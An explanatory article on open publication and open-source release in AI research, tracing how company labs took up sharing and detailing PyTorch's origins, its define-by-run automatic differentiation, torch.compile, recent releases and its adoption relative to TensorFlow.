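# Open publication and open-source release in AI research: PyTorch and the industrial labs

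## What AI labs can release, and how open publication became normal

Open publication in artificial intelligence means making research available to anyone through papers without a paywall, software under licences that permit reuse, and sometimes the trained systems themselves. Universities had long done this, and from about 2013 the research labs of large technology companies, including Google and Facebook (now Meta), did too, while competing with one another on products and for staff. The best-known result is PyTorch, a free software library that Facebook's AI lab began in 2016 and that researchers now use for most of their experiments.

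### Neural networks and the software that trains them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say), passes them through layers of simple units, and produces an answer, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog. Each connection between two units multiplies the number passing along it by its own adjustable value, called a weight. The weights usually start out random, and training adjusts them automatically.

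A toy network with a single weight w predicts an output by computing w × x. If w is 1, an input of 2 gives a prediction of 2. If the right answer y is 6, the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient, the rate at which the error changes as w changes, is 2(wx − y)x, or −16 here. The minus sign means that a larger w would reduce the error, so the training program increases w by a small step. With a step size of 0.05, w goes from 1 to 1.8 and the error falls from 16 to 5.76. Training a large language model consists of steps like this, each adjusting billions of weights at once.

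Nearly all of this arithmetic is multiplication of large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw images on screens, do this multiplication far faster than ordinary processors. Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, recounts that GPUs sped up one neural network nearly twentyfold in 2004 and other learning algorithms by up to 72.6 times in 2008. Developing a leading model now takes tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips running for weeks or months and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Very few outsiders could repeat that work, even with perfect instructions.

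A framework is a software library for defining, training and running neural networks, such as PyTorch or Google's TensorFlow and JAX. Frameworks provide fast GPU versions of the standard operations and compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule of calculus to each operation the program ran. Without automatic differentiation, a researcher who changed a network's design had to derive the new gradients by hand and then program them.

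### What a lab can release

Suppose a lab has trained a network that translates between two languages. If it publishes only a paper, outsiders learn the idea and the reported scores, and they can try to rebuild the system from the description. This is slow and often fails. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) cites one researcher, Raff, who tried to reimplement 255 machine learning papers from scratch and succeeded with 63.4% of them. Papers have page limits, and authors often leave out the settings that made an experiment work.

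If the lab adds the experiment's code, an outsider can rerun the experiment, find the missing settings, and swap components to see what changes. What an outsider can do depends on which code the lab releases. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) distinguishes papers that come with a trained model and the code to run it from papers that also include the training code. Without the training code, an outsider can check that the model translates as well as its makers reported, but can't know how they trained it or on what data.

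A general framework, which contains no discovery about translation, lets outsiders build and train their own networks on any problem without first writing the gradient and GPU software. If other labs use the same framework, outsiders can also read and reuse those labs' experiments with little conversion.

Releasing the weights gives others the result of training, the most expensive step, so they don't have to repeat it. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the translator on their own machines, keep sensitive documents there, study its internals, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples (for a third language, perhaps). The lab cannot take the weights back once people have copied them. In 2023, Meta did the opposite with its language model LLaMA, at first releasing the code for training and running it but not the weights. Outsiders then needed enough computing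 power and data to train the model themselves, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains.

When a lab releases its data, other researchers can train a competing method on the same examples, so that a difference in scores reflects the method rather than the data. They can also search the data for errors, or for test questions included in the training set by mistake. The data is rarely a single dataset. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists separate datasets for the first round of training, fine-tuning, human preferences between answers, and evaluation. A lab may release any of these without the others.

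The training recipe is the set of data choices, settings and procedures needed to train the model again from the start. With the full recipe, an outsider who can pay for the chips can change one part, such as the filter that removed low-quality text, and measure the effect on the resulting model, which they could not do with the weights alone.

Companies can also release none of these and sell access instead. Customers send requests through an app or a programming interface to a model on the company's computers, and receive answers. Some companies also let customers fine-tune the model this way, without giving them the weights.

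### Open source and open weights

In ordinary software, "open source" means a program comes with its source code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The term fits a framework like PyTorch exactly but a trained model badly, because the file people download is a list of numbers, and the nearest equivalent to source code is the material used to produce them.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, tried to settle what counts as open source AI with a definition published in 2024. Users must be free to use the system for any purpose, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to release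 the data itself, since some data is private or belongs to others. Critics consider this too lenient, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves the label "fully open source AI" for systems that also come with their training data.

Few well-known models meet even the more lenient standard. Most models that companies advertise as open source are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the weights, but usually not the training data or the full recipe. Meta's Llama models come with code for running them but not for training them, under a licence that restricts some uses. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the definition requires. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out that half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's data carry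 a licence that the Initiative approves, but a developer can release a model under such a licence and still keep the recipe secret.

Most of the more complete releases come from outside the large companies. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on many criteria, rates the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab, as much more open than Llama.

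### Preprints, conferences and benchmarks

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, while other sciences use journals. Selective conferences accept between 10% and 30% of submissions, and authors whose paper is rejected wait months for the next deadline, sometimes several times. They can avoid this wait by posting a preprint, which is a paper made public before peer review or without it. Computer scientists almost always post preprints on arXiv, a free server that dates from 1991.

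Sutton and Gong (2017) measured how quickly researchers took up posting papers on arXiv by matching the papers of 63 leading computer science conferences against arXiv's records. The share on arXiv rose from about 1% in 2007 to 23% in 2017. In machine learning it was over 60% by 2017, while some other branches of computer science hardly used arXiv. At the International Conference on Machine Learning that year, 48% of accepted papers had gone online before the conference announced its decisions. The matching was deliberately strict, so these figures are, if anything, too low. Early posting sped up research, and Sutton and Gong describe influential papers whose successors had already appeared, sometimes in the same conference session, by the time the original papers were presented. Early posting also made review less anonymous, since a referee who follows arXiv may well know who wrote a paper.

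The International Conference on Learning Representations, then new, made its submissions and reviews public. Yann LeCun, who later became the first head of Facebook's AI lab, had argued for this model in 2009. The conference received 67 submissions in 2013 and 647 in 2017.

The volume of submissions has since become a problem. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions across all sciences in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris attributes part of the recent doubling to AI tools that make papers quicker to produce. On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month, a rule that Avasthi (2026) attacked for rationing science according to how much spare time volunteer moderators have. Submissions still rose that month, to 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's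 *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

Preprints spread claims quickly, and benchmarks let readers compare them. In machine learning, a benchmark is a shared dataset with an agreed way of scoring. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces the custom to the late 1980s, when David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. Researchers had long split data into training and test sets, but now everyone used the same split data, so scores from company and university labs could be compared. The most famous benchmark is ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. A neural network won it in 2012 by a margin that turned much of the field towards such networks.

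Releasing code was the last practice to become common. Coakley and colleagues used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences, and found that the share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. Over the same years the number of papers grew from 1,206 to 12,026. Hicsonmez and colleagues studied a partly different set of conferences and tried to download each repository, most of which are on the code-hosting site GitHub. They put the share at only about half for 2024. Dead links probably explain some of the gap. Hicsonmez and colleagues also report a marked decline in 2025, but their counts only partly support this. At most of the conferences, the share of papers with any working code barely changed, but training code became rarer. At NeurIPS, the largest of the conferences, the share of accepted papers with training code fell from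 about 47% to 36%. Far more links than usual failed to open for NeurIPS, so part of the drop may be an artefact.

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician Donoho (2023) argues that these customs, more than any particular invention, explain the pace of machine learning. Where researchers share data and code and compete on public challenges, anyone can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, and good ideas spread with almost no effort. Donoho argues that progress slows if any of these elements is missing. The million-dollar Netflix contest of 2009, for instance, had public data and a public ranking, but the competing teams did not generally share code. The argument is attractive but hard to test, because Donoho also describes enormous growth in computing power and industrial spending over the same decade, and either could account for much of the progress.

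### How company labs took up the habit

The first widely used frameworks came from academic research. Torch began in 2002 at Idiap, a Swiss research institute. Theano appeared in 2010 at the University of Montreal, and Caffe in 2014 at the University of California, Berkeley. A reading list from the Bau Lab, an academic research group, points out that all three build on an idea Léon Bottou and Patrick Gallinari published in 1990, which was to treat a network as a graph of modules that can each compute both their output and their gradients. Later company frameworks, including PyTorch, use the same idea.

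Companies meanwhile hired many academics. Google recruited Geoffrey Hinton, whose students had built the winning ImageNet network, and Facebook opened its lab under LeCun in 2013. These researchers kept publishing at the same conferences. At first, companies shared their papers more widely than their software. In 2011, Google built an internal system called DistBelief, which trained a network to recognise cats and human faces from unlabelled YouTube frames. Outsiders could read about the result, but Google never released DistBelief, as Willis (2015) noted in *TensorFlow* when the system's successor appeared.

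Google made that successor, TensorFlow, open source on 9 November 2015. In its announcement, *TensorFlow*, the company said it hoped researchers would exchange ideas "through working code rather than just research papers". A year later, more than 480 people had contributed to it directly, including students and developers at other large companies, according to Stone's *Celebrating TensorFlow’s First Year* (2016).

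On 11 December 2015, a month after TensorFlow's release, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit lab with $1 billion in commitments from its backers. The founders said they would strongly encourage their researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and that the lab would let everyone use any patents it obtained. Fortune (2015) contrasted this with existing research with close commercial ties, which was often published in papers but ultimately served business interests.

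The promise was looser than its reputation suggests, because it encouraged publication without requiring it, and the founders' list didn't mention weights or data. In an early mission text, written when it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI already expected to create formal processes for keeping some information private in the long term. It later withheld the details of its strongest models, as did most of its rivals. In 2015, though, a new lab that wanted to attract good researchers advertised its openness.

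Dean, who helped to build TensorFlow, thinks it is clear that open frameworks speed up the whole field by making it easier for researchers to build on one another's work. Dean also notes that the number of machine learning preprints grew more than thirty-two-fold between 2009 and 2018. But a count of preprints measures how much people write, and budgets, staff and GPUs also grew in those years, so the increase doesn't show that openness itself sped up research. Any effect could have differed by type of release, with free frameworks making a large difference and published weights a small one, or the reverse.

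## How PyTorch works and where its design came from

PyTorch's developers built it largely from code and ideas that other groups had already made public. *PyTorch's design origins* (Chintala, 2023) gives the fullest account of who contributed what. Soumith Chintala was one of those developers and is plainly proud of the result, but papers by the PyTorch team and the makers of Chainer, a Japanese framework, support his main points.

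### From Torch7 to PyTorch

By about 2010 the Swiss library Torch had become Torch7, a version by Ronan Collobert, Clément Farabet and Koray Kavukcuoglu. Researchers wrote their experiments in Lua, a small scripting language, while the heavy arithmetic ran in C and in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. The Lua and C code were so entangled that the fast arithmetic was hard to use from another language. Meanwhile researchers were moving to Python, which had free libraries for numerical work, statistics and plotting. *PyTorch* (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, 2019), the main paper on the framework, notes that from 2014 most frameworks settled on a Python interface.

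Between late 2015 and mid-2016, volunteers among Torch7's contributors separated its C and CUDA code from Lua so that programs in other languages could call it. The volunteers, who included Luca Antiga, Andreas Köpf, Adam Paszke and Chintala, organised the work in an online chat room. They agreed that Torch needed a modern design but had not yet worked out what it should be.

Facebook's AI lab then had about three people working on Torch: Chintala, Gregory Chanan and Trevor Killeen. In early 2016 Paszke, from the University of Warsaw, asked Chintala about internships, and Chintala suggested he spend one building the next version of Torch. Sam Gross, who was between projects at the lab, joined full-time. So did Zeming Lin, who had kept telling the others that Chainer was the best framework. The team started from a copy of Torch7's C and CUDA code, converted its library of network layers from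 Lua to Python so that Torch7 users could load their saved models, and wrote the rest from scratch.

The new design drew mainly on two earlier projects. One was torch-autograd, an add-on for Torch7 that Alex Wiltschko and Farabet had written at Twitter. It computed gradients for ordinary Lua code and was a port of HIPS/autograd, a Python library by Dougal Maclaurin, David Duvenaud, Matt Johnson and Ryan Adams. The other was Chainer, which the Tokyo company Preferred Networks had released in 2015. *Automatic differentiation in PyTorch*, a 2017 workshop paper by Paszke, Gross and colleagues, credits Torch, Chainer and HIPS/autograd. The team had thought "autograd" was the field's general word for automatic differentiation, so they named their own module torch.autograd. They later apologised to Johnson and the other HIPS/autograd developers for the name clash.

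PyTorch also influenced Chainer. Responding to people online who dismissed PyTorch as a copy of Chainer, Chintala says the two came to look alike partly because Chainer changed. In Chainer's first version, a programmer had to pass every layer of a network to a constructor or add it with a special command. In PyTorch, the programmer could write self.conv = nn.Conv2d(...), and the framework would find the layer's weights. According to Chintala, Chainer's second version adopted some of PyTorch's new ideas, including its way of catching unsafe changes to stored numbers.

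In *Chainer*, Tokui, Okuta and colleagues (2019) instead emphasize Chainer's role, writing that it introduced this object-oriented style of defining networks in 2015 and that PyTorch and TensorFlow followed. The two accounts are compatible because Chainer's idea was to write each part of a network as a class that holds its own weights, and PyTorch simplified how the class keeps track of them. The sample code in the 2019 paper uses direct assignment and the name Parameter, both of which Chintala lists as PyTorch's additions.

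After working on HIPS/autograd, Johnson, Maclaurin and others created JAX, and PyTorch's developers later borrowed from it. When Chainer's developers wanted to stop working on it, Preferred Networks joined the PyTorch community. The 2019 PyTorch paper has 21 authors, ten of whom gave affiliations outside Facebook, including Google, Twitter and NVIDIA.

Torch7 is the only one of these projects known to have supplied a large amount of code. The team took mostly design ideas from Chainer and torch-autograd, and learned some of them by talking with Chainer's developers, who were their friends. Freely available code therefore explains part of this exchange, along with friendship and a shared willingness to discuss unfinished work.

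### Defining a network by running it

To compute gradients, a framework needs a record of which operations a network performs and in what order, called the computational graph. In Theano, Caffe and early TensorFlow, the programmer first declared the whole graph, and the framework then ran it repeatedly on different data. Tokui and colleagues call this "define-and-run". In a define-by-run framework such as Chainer or PyTorch, each line of code computes its result immediately, and the framework records the graph as it goes.

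The difference is easiest to see in a loop whose length depends on its input:

```
def grow(x, w):
    while x < 100:
        x = x * w
    return x
```

If w is 3 and x starts at 2, the loop multiplies four times, producing 6, 18, 54 and 162. If x starts at 50, it multiplies once, producing 150, and stops. PyTorch records the multiplications that ran in each case and gets the right gradient both times. The first result is 2w⁴, whose derivative at w = 3 is 8 × 27 = 216. The second is 50w, whose derivative is 50.

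This loop wouldn't work with a declared graph, because Python runs only once, to build the graph, before x has a value to compare with 100. The programmer has to build the loop into the graph. TensorFlow supplied special operators for this, such as Switch and Merge, which send values down one path or another. The results were correct, but the code no longer looked like Python, and programmers could not use standard debugging tools to inspect the graph while it ran.

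This mattered little for early image networks, which performed the same operations on pictures of the same size, but more for text, because sentences differ in length and the networks then common in translation processed them word by word. Some training methods were also hard to fit into a fixed structure. In a generative adversarial network, one network learns to produce fake images that fool a second, which learns to tell them from real ones. Training uses two measures of error, each of which depends on both networks. Paszke and colleagues write the training procedure in 14 lines of Python, not counting the networks.

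Declaring the whole graph in advance lets a framework rearrange it to save time and memory, and run it without Python, for instance on a phone. Chintala conceded these advantages in an early O'Reilly interview, *Why AI and machine learning researchers are beginning to embrace PyTorch*. At the time, Facebook's researchers worked in PyTorch and then converted finished models to another framework, Caffe2, for use in products. Researchers still strongly preferred to work without declaring graphs. *PyTorch 2* (Ansel, Yang and colleagues, 2024) says this preference led frameworks built around declared graphs, including TensorFlow, to adopt define-by-run as well.

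### How PyTorch computes a gradient

Suppose the one-weight network from earlier also has a bias b, a number added at the end, so it predicts w × x + b. If x = 2, w = 3 and b = 1, the prediction is 7. If the right answer y is 5, the error is 2 and the squared error, called the loss, is 4. Training requires the derivatives of the loss with respect to w and b, which together make up the gradient.

One way to find out is to change w slightly and recompute the loss. If w rises from 3 to 3.01, the prediction becomes 7.02 and the loss 4.0804, so the loss grows about 8 times as fast as w. But this method requires a separate run of the network for every weight, and a large model has billions of weights.

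Reverse-mode automatic differentiation gets all the answers from one run forwards and one backwards. Paszke and colleagues cite a 1980 doctoral thesis for it, so the method is far older than any of these frameworks. It starts from the loss and applies the chain rule to one operation at a time:

1. The loss is the error squared, so it changes at twice the error, 2 × 2 = 4, for each unit of change in the error.
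2. The error is the prediction minus 5, so it changes exactly as much as the prediction does. The derivative for the prediction is also 4.
3. The prediction is w × x plus b, so it changes exactly as much as either of them. The derivative for b is therefore 4, and so is the one for the product w × x.
4. The product changes x = 2 times as fast as w, so the derivative for w is 4 × 2 = 8.

Both derivatives are positive, so training lowers both w and b. With a step size of 0.01, w becomes 3 − 0.08 = 2.92 and b becomes 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. The prediction is now 5.84 + 0.96 = 6.8, the error is 1.8, and the loss has fallen from 4 to 3.24.

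To do this automatically, PyTorch attaches a small record to each result as the program computes it. The record contains the rule for the operation's derivative, any numbers that the rule will need, and links to the records of the inputs. For this network:

| Operation | Result | Numbers kept for later | Derivative of the loss (read upwards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| product = w × x | 6 | x = 2 | for w: 4 × 2 = 8 |
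| prediction = product + b | 7 | none | for the product: 4; for b: 4 |
| error = prediction − y | 2 | none | for the prediction: 4 |
| loss = error² | 4 | error = 2 | for the error: 2 × 2 = 4 |

When the programmer calls loss.backward(), PyTorch follows the links from the loss back to w and b and fills in the last column. It doesn't compute a derivative for x or y, which are data and don't change during training. In a real network each of these numbers is a tensor, an array that may hold millions of values, but the procedure is the same.

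PyTorch provides gradients in two ways, each from a different earlier library. The usual way, from Chainer, stores each gradient alongside its weight. The other, in the style of HIPS/autograd, is a function that takes the loss and a list of weights and returns the gradient for each weight.

Chintala described the method to O'Reilly as a tape recorder that records the operations and replays them backwards. Each result in PyTorch actually carries only the part of the history that led to it, rather than sharing a single tape, as Paszke and colleagues explained in 2017. If a program discards a result, PyTorch can immediately free the memory for that part of the history. Separate parts of a program can also build separate graphs at the same time without interfering with each other.

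The backward pass is harder to inspect than the forward pass because library code runs it, rather than the researcher's own code. PyTorch therefore lets researchers attach a hook, a function they write that runs whenever a chosen gradient is ready and can print or replace it. They can also add operations that PyTorch lacks by supplying a function and the rule for its derivative. The function can use code from outside libraries such as SciPy, a Python collection of scientific routines.

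### How a Python library stays fast

Python is slow at arithmetic, and its standard version lets only one thread of a program run Python code at a time. Paszke and colleagues, who developed PyTorch, considered it acceptable to lose 10% of speed for a much simpler framework, but not 100%.

Their main solution was to do very little in Python. The researcher's script determines which operation comes next, and compiled C++ and CUDA code carries it out. The first version also computed gradients partly in Python, but the developers soon found this too slow and moved most of that code to C++. By 2017 PyTorch could start an operation in as little as 3.4 millionths of a second, including the bookkeeping for its gradient, compared with 1.7 for the same kind of operation without gradients. The backward pass runs in C++ on several threads.

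PyTorch also avoids making Python wait for the GPU. When the script reaches a multiplication, PyTorch puts it in the GPU's queue, and Python goes on to the next line while the GPU works. Paszke and colleagues timed this on ResNet-50, a standard image network, and found that the GPU took about three times as long to carry out the operations as the main processor took to queue them. The GPU therefore always had work waiting, and Python's slowness added almost no time. This works less well when operations are very small, because the GPU may finish each one before Python has queued the next. Python also has to wait whenever the script needs a result from the GPU, for instance to print the loss.

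Memory management could have disrupted this arrangement, because almost every operation needs space for its result. NVIDIA's standard command for freeing GPU memory may halt the program until the GPUs have finished all their queued work. PyTorch's caching allocator avoids the command by keeping used blocks of memory and reusing them for later results. In the ResNet-50 test, memory requests dramatically slowed the first training step but not the following ones, when PyTorch could reuse memory it already held.

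PyTorch counts how many parts of a program still use each tensor, and frees the tensor's memory for reuse as soon as the count reaches zero. Torch7 had relied on Lua's garbage collector, which looks for unused data only from time to time. Torch7 users often added commands throughout their code to force a collection, hoping to avoid running out of memory.

Researchers can save more memory by changing a tensor in place instead of creating a new one, but this can silently make a gradient wrong. Suppose y is the hyperbolic tangent of x, a common function in neural networks. Its derivative is 1 − y², so PyTorch keeps y for the backward pass. If x is 0, then y is 0 and the derivative is 1. If the program then adds 3 to y in place, the stored value becomes 3 and the formula gives 1 − 9 = −8 instead of 1.

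To catch this mistake, PyTorch gives each block of stored numbers a version counter that goes up by one with every in-place change. It records the count when it keeps a value and checks it again before using the value. If the counts differ, the program stops with an error, and the researcher has to rewrite the line. Copying every value PyTorch keeps would prevent the problem, but it would take extra time and memory even in programs that never make the mistake.

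Paszke and colleagues compared PyTorch's training speed with that of five other frameworks on six networks, using a workstation with one GPU. PyTorch was always within 17% of the fastest framework. The gap was largest on MobileNet, a small image network, where PyTorch processed 463 images a second and Baidu's PaddlePaddle processed 557. On a translation network, PyTorch processed 15,512 words or word pieces a second, compared with 9,631 for TensorFlow.

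The comparison was incomplete. TensorFlow was the only rival with a result for the translation and recommendation networks, and PyTorch's speed on one of the image networks varied by about 20%. The PyTorch team also ran the tests themselves. But their conclusion was modest, and a plausible explanation is that all these frameworks use the same NVIDIA libraries for most of the work. In 2019, on one GPU, define-by-run slowed networks like these little or not at all.

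### Compiling programs with torch.compile

As GPUs became faster, the time lost by handling operations one by one mattered more. Suppose a program doubles a million numbers and then adds one to each. Ordinary PyTorch reads the numbers from the GPU's memory, doubles them and writes them back, then reads them all again to add one. A compiler given both operations can fuse them, so that the GPU reads each number once, does both calculations and writes the result. To do this, the compiler needs a graph of several operations before they run, which PyTorch had given up by using define-by-run.

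PyTorch's developers tried several ways to recover such graphs from ordinary Python code. One tool, torch.jit.trace, ran the program once on an example input and recorded the operations. If the program contained an "if" statement, the recording included only the branch the example took, so later inputs could silently produce wrong answers. Another tool, torch.jit.script, translated the Python source code into a restricted language called TorchScript. It was safer, but a single unsupported Python feature made the whole program fail, and Ansel and colleagues had heard of teams spending weeks or months adapting a large model.

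A third approach, lazy tensors, delayed each operation until a whole graph had accumulated. It gave correct results, but on one set of models the extra bookkeeping added 38% to inference time and 90% to training time.

JAX largely avoids the problem by placing more restrictions on users' code. Its developers designed it around a compiler from the start. A function to be compiled must depend only on its inputs and change nothing outside itself, and it can't use an ordinary Python "if" or "while" on values that the network computes. PyTorch's developers could not impose such rules later because people had already written a huge number of models without them.

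Their answer was torch.compile, officially released in March 2023. A programmer adds one line to an existing model, and the rest happens while the program runs:

1. Just before Python runs a function, a component called TorchDynamo reads the function's bytecode, the simple instructions into which Python translates source code. It collects runs of PyTorch operations into graphs.
2. It attaches guards, which are conditions under which each graph remains valid. Suppose a function doubles its input if it contains more than five numbers, and otherwise adds two. If the first input has eight numbers, TorchDynamo records only the doubling, with the guard that the input must have more than five. An input of three numbers fails the check, and TorchDynamo compiles a second version.
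3. When TorchDynamo meets something it cannot put in a graph, such as a call to an outside library, it makes a graph break. It compiles what it has, lets Python run the difficult part normally, and starts a new graph afterwards.
4. Another component, TorchInductor, fuses the operations in each graph and generates new code for them. For GPUs it writes this code in Triton, a language that OpenAI developed and released.

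The loop in `grow` needs a graph break because its test depends on a computed value and not just on the size of the input. Python therefore runs the test as before. The program still gives the right answer, but the possible speedup is smaller.

Ansel and colleagues tested this on more than 180 models from three public collections. In the most varied collection, TorchDynamo handled 74 of the 80 models and TorchScript only 36. TorchScript failed on all 46 models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large library of open models, because they return results in a container that TorchScript does not support. On average, compiled models on an NVIDIA A100 GPU ran 2.27 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch when producing answers and 1.41 times as fast in training.

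Speedups varied widely between collections of models. When producing answers with 32-bit numbers, compiled Hugging Face models ran 1.47 times as fast as uncompiled ones, while a collection of image models ran 2.48 times as fast. Most of the gain came from fusion, or combining operations. When Ansel and colleagues switched off both steps that do this, compiled Hugging Face models ran slower than uncompiled ones. In the most varied collection, 16 of the 74 working models had ten or more graph breaks.

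These times leave out the first few runs, when most of the compiling happens, so a short experiment may run no faster or even take longer. The training figures also leave out the step that updates the weights. The baseline was ordinary PyTorch, so the results don't compare compiled PyTorch with JAX. But they show that researchers could keep writing ordinary Python and still get much of the benefit of a compiler.

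### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The project released four versions in 2025, 2.6 to 2.9. For 2026, it moved from quarterly releases to one every two months. Much of the work has gone into torch.compile and training across many GPUs.

TorchDynamo has to be updated for each new version of Python because the bytecode instructions it reads change. Python 3.14 needed only small changes to TorchDynamo but broke TorchScript, according to PyTorch's *Torch.compile support for Python 3.14 completed*. The project had by then decided to retire TorchScript, and deprecated it in version 2.10. Simpson (2026), in *Building the Open Intelligence Layer*, reports that contributors later closed more than 3,000 open issues in one month, clearing old problems from the TorchScript backlog. PyTorch 2.14, which PyTorch (2026) announced on 2 September, ran ordinary code on Python 3.15, but any call to torch.compile stopped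 with an error. Version 2.15 added the missing support eight weeks later.

Developers have also brought back some declarations as an option. PyTorch 2.8 added operators for branches and loops inside compiled models, and version 2.14 extended them to choices between more than two branches. A programmer can now use torch.while_loop to compile a loop like the one in grow as a whole. TensorFlow once required something similar of everyone, but PyTorch users can keep the plain Python loop until speed matters. Since version 2.9, they can also choose, for different parts of a program, whether a graph break stops it with an error or lets it continue. The error is useful for finding out why a compiled model is slower than expected.

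Communication between GPUs is often the bottleneck for the largest models. GPUs that train one model together must constantly exchange data, and a single stalled chip can halt the whole run. Version 2.14 added ways to rebuild a group of GPUs after a failure without restarting the job. Version 2.15, released on 28 October (PyTorch, 2026), made a rewritten communication system the default on NVIDIA hardware. If the GPUs stop responding, the new system records what each one was doing at that moment, so engineers no longer have to reproduce the failure to find the cause.

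Recent work on AMD, Intel and Apple hardware has also made PyTorch less dependent on NVIDIA's chips. *MPS in PyTorch 2.15* (Salia and Agrawal, 2026) describes how poorly PyTorch ran on Macs at the start of 2026, when even small models often ran into missing operations or used unexpected amounts of memory. Salia and Agrawal's team at Hugging Face runs real models on Macs, looks for what fails or runs slowly, and contributes the fixes to PyTorch. Version 2.15 lets Mac users store numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory those numbers take up.

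## How PyTorch became shared infrastructure, and who controls it

Researchers tried PyTorch because it was well designed. They stayed partly because other people were sharing code and models for it, and the more they shared, the more a newcomer lost by choosing something else. Meta wrote most of PyTorch and made the final decisions about it until September 2022, when it transferred the project to a non-profit foundation.

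### Adoption since 2018

Horace He, then a student at Cornell University, published a detailed early count in The Gradient's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019*. He checked every paper at the main AI conferences for mentions of PyTorch or TensorFlow. He excluded papers that mentioned both and papers by authors from Google or Facebook, who might have used their employer's framework by default.

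| Conference | PyTorch papers, 2018 and 2019 | TensorFlow papers, 2018 and 2019 | PyTorch's share of the two, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR (images) | 82, 280 | 116, 125 | 69% |
| NAACL (language) | 12, 66 | 34, 21 | 76% |
| ACL (language) | 26, 103 | 34, 33 | 76% |
| ICLR (general) | 24, 70 | 54, 53 | 57% |
| ICML (general) | 23, 69 | 40, 53 | 57% |

Across the five conferences, the number of papers mentioning PyTorch rose from 167 to 588 in a year, while the number mentioning TensorFlow rose only from 278 to 285. A paper can mention a framework without using it, and Horace He, who did the count, had just spent a summer as an intern on PyTorch's compiler, though the count was a separate project. Neither point could account for so large a change.

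A broader count gave a more even result. O'Reilly's *One simple graphic* searched the full text of arXiv papers from the first half of 2019 and found about 1,800 that mentioned each framework. Mentions of PyTorch had nearly tripled in a year. The search included papers that named both frameworks, perhaps only to compare them, and papers from outside the leading conferences, where researchers may be slower to adopt new tools.

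Companies were slower to change. The Gradient article found 1,541 job advertisements for TensorFlow and 1,437 for PyTorch in 2018 and 2019. In an April 2019 survey of software developers, 10.3% used TensorFlow and 3.3% used PyTorch or its predecessor Torch, according to KDnuggets' *OpenAI is Adopting PyTorch… They Aren’t Alone* (2020). TensorFlow had come out earlier and could run finished models on phones and on servers without Python. OpenAI moved to PyTorch in January 2020.

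For later years, PyTorch's share of AI research code is usually given as about 70%. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) uses data from Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their code, where almost 70% of machine learning papers with code used PyTorch. Meta's *How PyTorch unlocks AI research and productization at scale* (August 2025) also gives 70% for "AI research implementations", and 63% for models in training. Meta did not explain how it got these numbers, and the 70% may just repeat the Papers with Code figure. A share of papers with code also leaves out everything that companies keep private.

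TensorFlow still came first in a March 2026 survey by the market research firm IT Brand Pulse. *Brand Leader Report AI Model Development Frameworks March 2026* (2026) gave it 37.8% of the votes for market leader and PyTorch 31.9%. But the survey measured brand reputation, which can last long after researchers have switched to another framework.

### How users attract more users

At language conferences in 2019, about three-quarters of the papers that used either PyTorch or TensorFlow used PyTorch. A doctoral student who wanted to improve a published translation method but preferred TensorFlow would often have had to rewrite the method before changing anything. The student's colleagues probably used PyTorch too, as did most of the people who might later build on the student's code. For these reasons, The Gradient predicted that researchers would be slow to return to TensorFlow even if it became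 just as good.

Google's own researchers were also at a disadvantage, because outsiders were less likely to build on code they couldn't easily use. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA competed with Google's cloud business, so they had a reason to support the main alternative to Google's framework.

Hugging Face's Transformers library shows the same process on a larger scale. A file of weights is useless without a model definition, the code that specifies the model's layers and how they connect. Transformers collects these definitions. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) reports that between November 2020 and December 2025 the library grew from 40 model designs to more than 400, and from about 1,000 compatible sets of weights to more than 750,000. Daily installations rose from 20,000 to over 3 million, though there are far fewer users than installations because automated systems constantly reinstall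 libraries.

Other software now depends on these definitions. vLLM and SGLang are inference engines, which run finished models efficiently for many users at once. Their developers used to write a new version of each model, but both engines can now take the definition from Transformers, so a new model can work in them as soon as someone adds it to the library. Hugging Face's *Transformers* describes the library as a pivot that also connects most training tools. A lab can write its definition once, in PyTorch, and use it with all these programs, and each new program gives labs another reason to use PyTorch.

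With version 5 of Transformers, Hugging Face decided to phase out support for TensorFlow and for Flax, a neural network library for JAX, leaving PyTorch as the only framework underneath the library. Hugging Face is working with JAX developers to keep models compatible, but anyone who prefers another framework now depends on that work. The decision is stronger evidence of PyTorch's position than any of the recent percentages, since Hugging Face had a commercial interest in serving every large group of users.

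### TensorFlow and JAX

TensorFlow's developers responded early, announcing in late 2018 that version 2.0 would by default use eager execution, their name for define-by-run. According to the Gradient article, the two frameworks were almost identical to program in this mode.

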